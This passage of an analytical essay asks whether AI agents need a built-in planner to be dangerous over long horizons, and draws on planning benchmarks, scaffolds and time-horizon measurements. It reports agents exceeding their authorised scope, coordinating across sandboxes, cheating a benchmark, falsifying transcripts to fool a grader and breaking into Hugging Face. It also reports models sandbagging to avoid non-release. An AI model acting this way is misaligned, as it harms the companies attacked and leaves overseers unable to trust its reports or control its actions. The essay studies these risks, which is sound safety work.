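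Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the ordinary tasks than the best classical planner, and almost as many of the obscured ones. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to training for reasoning. This is further evidence that such training helps a great deal in practice, although the two models may differ in other ways. GPT-5 also produced one valid plan of 1,729 steps.

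Familiarity with the problems explains some of the success. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight problem types from their structure despite the random names. It never recognised the other four, but still solved almost as many tasks in each as it had with ordinary names.

A long plan does not always require much foresight. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a simple method that works for any number of blocks. The language models were strongest where the same pattern of actions repeats. But in Sokoban, Gemini solved 15 of the 45 ordinary tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini also trailed Scorpion Maidu in the other three types of task that involve moving people, vehicles or goods. Its overall lead therefore shows that it can produce plans for many kinds of task, but not that it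 searches better than a program designed to search.

Byrnes told Sharkey in 2023 that he expected a learned planner to be far worse than a hand-written one. Learned planners are no longer far worse on this benchmark by number of tasks solved, but they still need far more computing resources, which was the basis of his argument about sorting and Fourier transforms. The classical planners typically took seconds on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini also wrote much more when the names were obscured, and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 tokens of reasoning.

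The benchmark doesn't cover some of the hardest parts of a treacherous turn. Each task lists every available action and its exact effects, and no task involves people whose reactions the planner has to guess. Any valid plan also counts as a solution, and classical planners keep a clear advantage over language models when the task is to find the shortest plan.

### Whether a space for reasoning counts as a built-in planner

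Byrnes made his prediction about a "human-written affordance for planning" in February 2023, 19 months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. The success of reasoning models fits his prediction if his phrase covers a space for written reasoning. Otherwise, their success is strong evidence that capable planning can develop without such an affordance.

There is a good case that DeepSeek's engineers gave R1-Zero an affordance for planning. They designed the training to make the model reason before answering. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out that R1-Zero's system prompt constrains its output to a specific reasoning format, and the model earned a reward for keeping to it. The engineers also decided how long the reasoning could be. Without a place to write, the model would have far too few sequential steps for a long plan. That place to write counts as an affordance because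 it makes long plans possible, even though it doesn't produce them. On this view, a company that trains a reasoning model differs from Future Company X, whose engineers did nothing to help their system plan.

On the other hand, the template contains no instructions for planning. A tree search has instructions for generating options, predicting their results and comparing them, whereas a model can fill a space for reasoning with anything. All ordinary language models also use the tokens they have already written as input. Researchers found that models often did better on hard problems if the prompt included "Let's think step by step", even though those models had no special space for reasoning. If being able to write text and use it as input counts as an affordance for planning, even GPT-2 had one, and having such an affordance doesn't distinguish systems that might be dangerous from those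 that are not.

The second case is stronger if the question is where the planning procedure comes from. MuZero's code runs a tree search from the start of training, before its network has learned anything about the game. R1-Zero also had its template from the start, but it did little checking or reconsidering until training had changed its weights. Like the DRC agent, it learned to plan in a system whose designers had provided room for planning, which is close to Sharkey's intermediate case.

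Byrnes could still choose the broader meaning of "affordance", in which a space for written reasoning is enough. Today's reasoning models would then already have the affordance, and his hunch would give no reason to think them safe. With the narrower meaning, the hunch does apply to these models, and it implies that their planning will remain too weak for a treacherous turn however much reinforcement learning they receive.

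## Agent software built around the model

Written reasoning lets a model plan within a single response, but the response changes nothing in the world until some software acts on it. That software is the scaffold. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that keeps crashing. A typical scaffold works as follows:

1. It assembles a prompt from the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of events so far. It may add an instruction to write or update a plan.
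2. It sends the prompt to the model, which replies with some reasoning and a command, such as one that runs the program's tests.
3. It carries out the command and adds the output to the record.
4. If the record has grown too long for the model to read, it drops or summarises the oldest parts. Some scaffolds also store notes that the model has chosen to keep.
5. It returns to the first step, unless the model has declared the task finished or used up its budget.

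Nothing in this loop compares possible futures, so any planning has to come from the model.

### From AutoGPT to coding agents

ReAct, a 2022 method, prompts a model to reason in writing before each action. In spring 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared, programmers released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which had the model write its own next prompts. *The Agency Overhang*, an essay from that spring, describes how such programs split planning and acting into separate parts, such as reading from and writing to memory or judging whether the last action had worked.

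The leading coding agents of 2026 are not much more elaborate. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, compared two of them in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a good tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both agents' prompts include an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

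The model decides what goes on the list and when to cross an item off, while the software only stores the list. The list can also hurt performance. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, realised only at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway instead of trying another approach. METR suggested that the model may be averse to reopening items it has already crossed off.

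### How often an agent should plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) used two environments to test whether agents do better when they write plans more often. In Partially Observable Graph Search, the agent moves through a network of points towards a target but sees only the part nearby, so it runs into dead ends. Crafter is a survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent finds food, makes tools and fights monsters.

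The researchers first changed only the instructions given to Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Some agents never wrote plans, some wrote one before every action, and others wrote one at fixed intervals. Each version played 100 times. Planning at fixed intervals gave the best results in both environments. The table shows the results for Crafter.

| When the agent wrote a plan | Average reward | Tokens written |
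|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning at every fourth step and lost most of the benefit. In the search task, the agents that planned at every step were the most likely to return to the point they had just left, which suggests that they may have lost the benefit because they kept changing plans.

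Paglieri and colleagues describe the choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. An agent should write a new plan when

V(c, new plan) − V(c, old plan) > C

Here c is what the agent knows, V is the future reward it can expect from following a plan, and C is the cost of planning, which includes tokens, delay and the instability from switching plans. The left side tends to grow as the old plan becomes outdated. The agent never calculates any of this, but training might teach it to act roughly as if it did. Instructions were not enough, because models told to plan only when necessary often planned either at every step or not at all.

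The training experiments used a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The 70-billion-weight model first played 1,024 games of Crafter, writing plans at varying intervals and in 16 styles. The small model learned to imitate these games, then was trained further by reinforcement learning. For comparison, other copies of the small model imitated the same games with the plans removed, or skipped the imitation stage.

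| Training of the small model | Reward without written plans | Reward when it chose when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

The fully trained small model slightly outscored the best version of the large one and wrote 85 per cent fewer tokens. But when the small model was trained with reinforcement learning alone, it did worse with plans than without them, even though it was told to plan, had a place to write and was rewarded for success. Giving a model the means to plan is therefore of little use if it can't yet write good plans. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did learn to reason well without examples, but its base model was more than 80 times as large.

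When the researchers penalised the agent for every token of planning, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed. They suspected that it had absorbed much of the planning into its weights, though they did not examine the weights, and good habits would explain the result equally well. When a person wrote its plans, the agent collected a diamond, the hardest achievement in the game, after about 20 attempts. It never did so on its own, which suggests that it could carry out better plans than it could devise.

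### What ARC-AGI-3 separates

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, can be used to compare different agent software built around the same model. The games are turn-based and come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, according to the April revision of its paper. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the Standard harness ("harness" is another word for scaffold), a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. Most of the rise must come from better models, because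 the harness provides little help.

ARC Prize also ran Astra on a second version, the Provider Adapter harness, which uses the context management that OpenAI designed for its models. The best score with this harness was 99.9 per cent.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
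| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had explained the effect in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning from move to move, and another, called compaction, to replace old material with a summary instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

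Neither setting is a planner. The software stores and shortens text, but it doesn't list possible actions, predict their results or choose between them. Similarly, a chess player who forgot all their analysis after each move would play much better with a notebook, but the player would still have to find the moves.

The gap does show how much long plans depend on memory. Similarly, the Sokoban network solved far fewer levels when Taufeeque and colleagues erased its stored paths. In that network the memory was part of the architecture, whereas an agent's scaffold determines how much of its earlier thinking is kept. Poor software can therefore hide an ability the model already has, and a change of software can be mistaken for progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent,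 although the figures came from different harnesses.

There is good evidence that Astra planned. On the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation to record in its notes the state of the game, the rules it had inferred and the sequences of moves it still had to make. With its maker's context management, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. An agent that relied on trial and error would have needed more actions.

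ARC Prize also tried a third harness, PRO-LONG, in which Astra could write and run code. Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to model the moving patrols, and then one to check its predictions against its observations. Because Astra wrote its own planner, an inspection of the harness before the game would not have found it.

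These games are still a favourable setting for planning because their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed. ARC Prize doesn't claim that they represent the complexity of the real world.

### Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of long tasks is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled people to do most of them and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t, which one can write as:

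P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The number b determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 0.86, an agent with a horizon of five hours will succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and about 12 per cent of 50-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a system where each repair exposes a new fault. This dependence makes the horizon relevant to planning, though an agent can also complete such a task by reacting to each fault as it appears.

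Horizons have grown very fast. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about four minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than 200 times as long. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. A commenter who appears to work at METR agreed that the set has too few long tasks, in a reply to the critical post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*.

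METR published a new report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the report adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The models were weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives Astra's horizon as about a human work week and the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, but he took these figures from another outlet.

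Agents' time horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on the company's own research, estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This suggests that agents succeed half the time on tasks of very roughly two or three hours, not a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. METR says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that the people it times lack the background knowledge of someone who does the work every day, which makes its horizons longer.

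Which figure matters more depends on the dangerous scheme. An agent trying to break into a computer gets clear feedback at each stage, much as in METR's tasks, but one trying to win the trust of a suspicious supervisor may not learn for weeks whether its plan is working.

### How much the scaffold adds

METR's measurements can also be used to test planners in the software. METR has mainly used two scaffolds of its own. One is a version of ReAct, in which the model acts, sees the result and repeats. The other, Triframe, calls the model many times before each action: once for strategic advice, several times to propose actions, and several more to compare the proposals. The software then carries out only the highest-rated action. Triframe therefore has a built-in planner, although a shallow one that chooses a single action at a time.

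If long tasks required such a planner, Triframe should clearly beat ReAct, the simple loop. In METR's preliminary measurements, GPT-5 seemed to do better with Triframe and Claude Opus 4.5 with ReAct.

The commercial scaffolds made no clear difference either. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, using Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe, using GPT-5. When it recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of them and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Raising Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its horizon. METR noted that people normally use these products interactively, whereas in its tests the agent works alone.

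*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a similar pattern for other scaffolds. With the same model, success rates differed by no more than eight percentage points, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. But on CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers, moving Opus 4.5 from a general scaffold to Claude Code nearly doubled its accuracy.

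In these comparisons, adding further machinery to a scaffold, including a human-written step for comparing actions, brings little consistent improvement. All the scaffolds provide tools, a record of events and a loop, so the comparisons don't show that an agent could do without those. Companies with strong commercial reasons to add a planner have also mostly settled on a loop and a to-do list. Both findings are evidence from current agents against Byrnes's prediction about what developers will build. However, his prediction concerned future AGI, which he doesn't expect to be a language model.

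### The planning overhang

If the model does most of the planning and the software is simple, a capable model might become a capable agent very quickly. *The Agency Overhang* made this argument about GPT-4, which did many short intellectual tasks very well but carried out multi-step plans poorly. It warned that better scaffolds or training might close the gap quickly, and that people would underestimate how fast. A 2024 version of the argument describes a planning overhang, in which language models are becoming good at planning and forecasting without having goals of their own. Their harmlessness is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once an agent with a goal can consult them.

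A model that only writes plans on request fails the third of Bush and colleagues' conditions, because its plans don't influence what it does. A loop that feeds the plan back to the model and carries out its steps satisfies that condition. The goal can be one sentence in a prompt. *The Agency Overhang* reports that within a day of AutoGPT's release, someone had told it to cause as much destruction and suffering as possible.

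The main objection is that AutoGPT caused no such destruction. The early scaffolds gave GPT-4 a goal, a memory and a loop, but the resulting agents achieved little and tended to repeat themselves or lose track of the task. A loop can't make up for a model that often gets single steps wrong, because the errors accumulate. Agents became useful when companies trained better models. Sceptics add that METR gained less from its long work on scaffolds than from waiting half a year for the next models.

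The objection was right about 2023 but is much weaker now. It shows that the early models were too unreliable, not that a simple loop is inadequate. With the models of 2026, the same general kind of loop completes tasks that take people many hours. Base models also had more reasoning ability than they normally displayed, which was an overhang of a sort, and reinforcement learning brought out far more of it than scaffolds did. The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that software can still bring out such ability, though in that case it mostly restored conditions for which OpenAI had trained its models.

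People who accept the argument disagree about the remedy. One option is to develop agents sooner, while the models they could use are still weak. *The Agency Overhang* rejected rushing to build agents and called for a pause in training more powerful models.

The loop makes the model pursue the goal in a user's prompt, which is dangerous if the user is malicious or the request is careless. A treacherous turn also requires the agent to have a goal that its overseers did not ask for and that it has reason to hide, and none of the scaffolds described here gives it one.

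## Long-horizon behaviour in tests and real incidents

By the spring of 2026, AI agents could carry out long attacks on simulated computer networks. In July, hundreds of them attacked a real company over several days. If these agents had no built-in planner, their conduct is direct evidence against the claim that agents need one to be dangerous over long horizons.

### Whether the agents had a built-in planner

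Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the complete designs of the models, so nobody outside the companies knows for certain how they are built. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the simulated attacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes the scaffold (the software around the models) for its shorter tasks as simple, but neither that post nor AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the scaffold for the longer simulations.

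In an August 2026 technical report on the real attack, OpenAI describes the main model as a research prototype about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company blames the attack on impossible tasks, the model's persistence and messages between agents. It traces some of the habits involved to reinforcement learning and does not name a search procedure among the causes. But OpenAI removed some details of the model's training from a report by outside investigators to protect its intellectual property.

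The reasoning that those investigators published looks like the work of a language model in an ordinary loop, since the agents weigh their options in writing and then act. This makes a built-in planner unlikely but doesn't rule one out. It is clearer that the agents' teamwork wasn't built in. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, so nobody had written a procedure for dividing this work between them.

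### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

An attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

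In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it in 3 of 10. The later Mythos version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts each, the difference between three successes and six could be chance. The results still give a rough idea of how reliable these agents are at each step. If all 32 steps were equally hard and any failure were final, an agent would need to get each step right about 96 per cent of the time to finish in 3 of 10 attempts, and about 98 per cent of the time to finish in 6 of 10. In practice, agents can finish as often with a lower success rate per step, because they can retry a failed step.

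In the April test, the models got further when they could use more tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million. This resembles the benefit a planner gets from more computation. However, an agent can use extra tokens to try more things as well as to think further ahead, and AISI's figures don't separate the two.

The simulations were easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. There were no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so it did not need to predict how anyone would respond. AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

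### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents.

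Some of the tasks were impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. The main events were as follows:

- **8 July:** An agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in software that many agents shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board.
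- **9 July:** The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, gained more flexible access to the internet and began several large joint projects.
- **10 July:** One agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, which had been exposed online.
- **11 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others dropped their projects to join in.
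- **12 July:** They reached administrator-level access on several groups of machines, less than 13 hours after first running their own commands on one. Early that day, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

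Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on the research prototype, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

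The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. Their counts are therefore approximate, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### How the agents planned together

The agent that started the message board was running out of its budget, which limited how much work it could do. It passed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which divided the work further. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with this coordinator.

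The agents also developed rules for working together. They named owners for shared resources, asked one another to hold off on risky changes and gave others a chance to veto proposals. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, they began to sign important messages cryptographically. The rules didn't always work. One agent allowed just 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, received none and went ahead.

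Nobody wrote a planner for this group, but OpenAI had trained the models in it to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this to unofficial channels, which some agents had already used in training. The group's organisation is therefore a good example of an ability that ordinary training produced without anyone designing it for this use.

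There is also evidence that individual agents plan. One agent considered sabotage that might have revealed a new way to cheat. It wrote that it was more than 90 per cent confident in its existing method, that the sabotage would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and that the risk of spoiling its own task might be more than 20 per cent. It abandoned the idea minutes before submitting its answer. As far as written reasoning can show, this meets the three conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning.

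Some agents instead ran experiments that were likely to end their own chances of success, because the results, which they would never see, might help the other agents. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then wrote that the sacrifice was rational because its own chances were probably near zero already.

### What the agents wanted

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for data that would help them pass the test and did not know they were hacking. OpenAI's technical report also says the agents tried to find solutions online.

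Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents already had the answers. In a summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents had developed a universal cheat within four hours. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of their later projects were attempts to deceive or tamper with this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find out how the scorer worked.

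The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons 100 agents gave when they joined the attack at its busiest time. The classifications showed 97 agents interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted the solutions and records. Many agents had only a vague hope of finding something useful. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

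The agents also knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that its user had authorised attacking only the target server. Another wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that they should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

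OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents pursued a passing score at the expense of the test's purpose, so it is misleading to say that they were simply completing a task. But they took the aim of passing from the test itself, and there is no evidence that they sought power for some unrelated purpose.

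### Deception in controlled tests

Researchers had already found deceptive behaviour in tests designed to provoke it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of cases. After o3 learned in training to reason about rules against deception, the rate fell to 0.4 per cent.

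In one test, models found documents saying that the company would not release a model that did too well on a chemistry exam. Some then answered questions wrongly on purpose. They hid an ability in order to be released, which is a small example of restraint for later gain. However, the researchers had supplied both the threat and a simple way to avoid it, and the whole scheme took place within a single test.

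The lower rate after training is hard to interpret because models sometimes recognised that they were being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they were more aware of this. Some of the improvement might therefore reflect better recognition of tests, in which case it would not fully carry over to ordinary use.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI later reviewed earlier training and evaluation runs and found deception outside tests of this kind. Models had sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that an automated grader would not notice their cheating. The models were very open about this in their written reasoning, and OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to deceive human reviewers.

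In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. An agent can exceed its scope without having a hidden aim, so this result alone does not show that the model was scheming.

### Comparison with a treacherous turn

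The table compares the three main cases with the demands of a treacherous turn.

| Requirement | AISI's simulated network | Attack on Hugging Face | Apollo Research and OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting aim | Supplied by the testers | Seen: joint projects lasted for days and survived the loss of individual agents | Inferred from written reasoning, within one test |
| Model of the overseers | Not tested | Inferred from written reasoning, mainly about an automated scorer | Inferred from written reasoning about tests and release decisions |
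| Restraint now for gain later | Not tested | Isolated hints, with no long period of good behaviour | Seen briefly, when models hid an ability |
| Success | Seen, in up to 6 of 10 attempts | Seen against Hugging Face, but not against the scorer | Deceptive acts seen, but no long scheme tested |

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a poor model of their overseers. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would inspect their transcripts, but OpenAI had not set up any such check. An agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated, so hundreds of agents worked for days to defeat a check that didn't exist. The agents also did little to disguise their written reasoning, although anyone who reviewed the transcripts could read it.

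The agents' attempts at concealment were more competent. They developed ways to make a transcript misrepresent what an agent had done, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases they identified were small experiments. The agents always said their aim was to deceive the scorer, but people would have read the same falsified records. No agent managed to remove earlier evidence during the period studied.

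The investigators found only weak signs that the agents tried to avoid human attention. Some agents gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. One considered keeping a method to itself until it had what it wanted, partly because wider use might lead someone to fix the weakness. This comes closest to the patience that a treacherous turn requires, but it concerned a single step in an attack already under way.

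Written reasoning is also an imperfect guide to an agent's intentions. Latent planning might leave no trace in it, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis may have missed subtle cases. A patient agent would be the hardest to find because its transcript would show only good behaviour. The investigators' failure to find one is therefore weaker evidence than the false entries they did find.

### Whether the claim survives

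The Hugging Face attack very probably refutes the claim that agents without a built-in planner can't cause serious harm over long horizons. The agents worked for days, recovered from setbacks, shared out difficult work and broke into a real company's systems. The remaining doubt is whether OpenAI's unpublished design included a planner. Even if it did, that planner would not explain how agents in separate sandboxes came to organise themselves.

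Byrnes, however, was writing about treacherous turns, and one can argue in his defence that the agents acted opportunistically within a task. The benchmark gave them their goal, and they usually learned quickly whether a step had worked. They didn't wait for a better moment or try to earn anyone's trust. The attack is also consistent with his more recent view that language models could pose a risk of catastrophe without becoming superintelligent.

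OpenAI's later experiments fit this interpretation. OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its commercial products could reduce the rate at which models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. An agent with a firm aim of its own should be harder to dissuade. But the rate could also fall if agents behaved well because they suspected closer supervision, so the experiments don't settle the matter.

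"Opportunism" also describes the individual steps better than the projects they belonged to. An opportunist might use stolen credentials it happened to find, but it would be less likely to hand a project to a successor or give up its own task so that other agents could learn something. The agents showed more foresight than the word suggests, though not the patience of a schemer.

The agents may have lacked a reason to be patient rather than the ability. Each had a limited budget and expected to stop once it submitted its answer, so it had nothing to gain from weeks of good behaviour. They also thought they had to get past a scorer, not a person. However, they misjudged that scorer for days, and a similar mistake about human overseers could make a treacherous turn fail at the first attempt. To find out whether such agents can wait, researchers would have to test them in settings where good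 behaviour over a long period leads to a later opportunity. Neither ExploitGym nor AISI's simulations included such a setting.

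## What each answer implies for safety measures

If dangerous planning requires a built-in planner, developers can leave it out, and regulators with access to the source code can look for one. A search procedure is fairly easy to recognise in code, but regulators would also have to inspect the training process, in case developers removed a planner before release.

A built-in planner may also make an agent easier to control, because its designers decide what it plans for.

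### LeCun's guardrails and Byrnes's reply

LeCun makes this case for his own architecture, whose planner looks for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. Designers can therefore add guardrails as extra costs. For example, a coffee-fetching robot could incur a small cost for every second it takes and a very large one for hitting a person. It would then reject a short route through a crowd before moving. LeCun wants designers to hard-wire the part of the cost that sets the agent's basic drives, so that training can't change it. He regards AI safety as an engineering problem, much like making aircraft safe.

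Byrnes agreed that this design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what to put in the cost, which he called an unsolved technical problem. LeCun's paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as possible drives, and Byrnes argued that each would give the agent a reason to seek power. A robot with a cost for a low battery might predict that people won't recharge it, and try to take control of its own power supply. Removing these drives wouldn't be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn, and even a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek power.

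LeCun also suggested social drives, such as finding people's joy and praise rewarding, but said little about how to program them, so Byrnes sketched a method. People would rate video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they show, and a network would learn to predict the ratings. Engineers would then freeze this network and add it to the AI's cost function. Byrnes imagined an AI that straps people to beds and keeps them on heroin so that they thank it constantly, a scene the network might give the highest rating. He did not claim that an AI would do exactly this, but he thought some failure of this general kind was likely.

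The network might assign the wrong cost to scenes unlike those it learned from, and a planner makes such errors more dangerous because it searches for plans with low costs. Suppose the network gives one plan in a million a cost that is far too low. A planner that examines ten random plans will almost never find such a plan, but one that examines a million has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and will then prefer it. Hard-wiring the cost stops it from changing over time, but also preserves these errors.

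This also limits what a regulator could learn from the code. A penalty for bumping into walls might be a single readable line, but a penalty for human suffering would probably be a trained network, as hard to interpret as any other. The regulator could still read the search procedure in that case.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to LeCun's design (H-JEPA) that might meet Byrnes's objections. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes still maintained in 2026 that nobody knows how to make such algorithms non-ruthless. He did not object to ruthless planners that play chess or design chips, so his concern is with agents that act in the wider world.

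### When the code contains no planner

If planning can be learned, finding no planner in the code doesn't show that the agent can't plan. The most direct evidence developers can use instead is a capability test, which measures how well an agent completes long tasks, whether its planning is built in or learned. But a low score doesn't prove that the agent lacks the ability. Different software around the same model can raise the score, and some models have deliberately answered badly when a good result could have prevented their release.

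Developers could also try to read an agent's plans from its activations before it acts, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. But they trained their probes on thousands of complete episodes, and nobody has comparable examples of a treacherous turn, because the agent would behave well until then. Researchers could stage some examples, but they could not be sure that a real scheme would look the same inside the network. They would also have a harder time knowing where to look, because a plan to deceive a supervisor isn't laid out on a board like a Sokoban plan.

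### Redirecting a learned search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed changing a network's goal as well as reading its plans. He made two assumptions. The first is that the network has an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. The second is that training has given it a general-purpose search that can pursue different goals. The method then has three steps:

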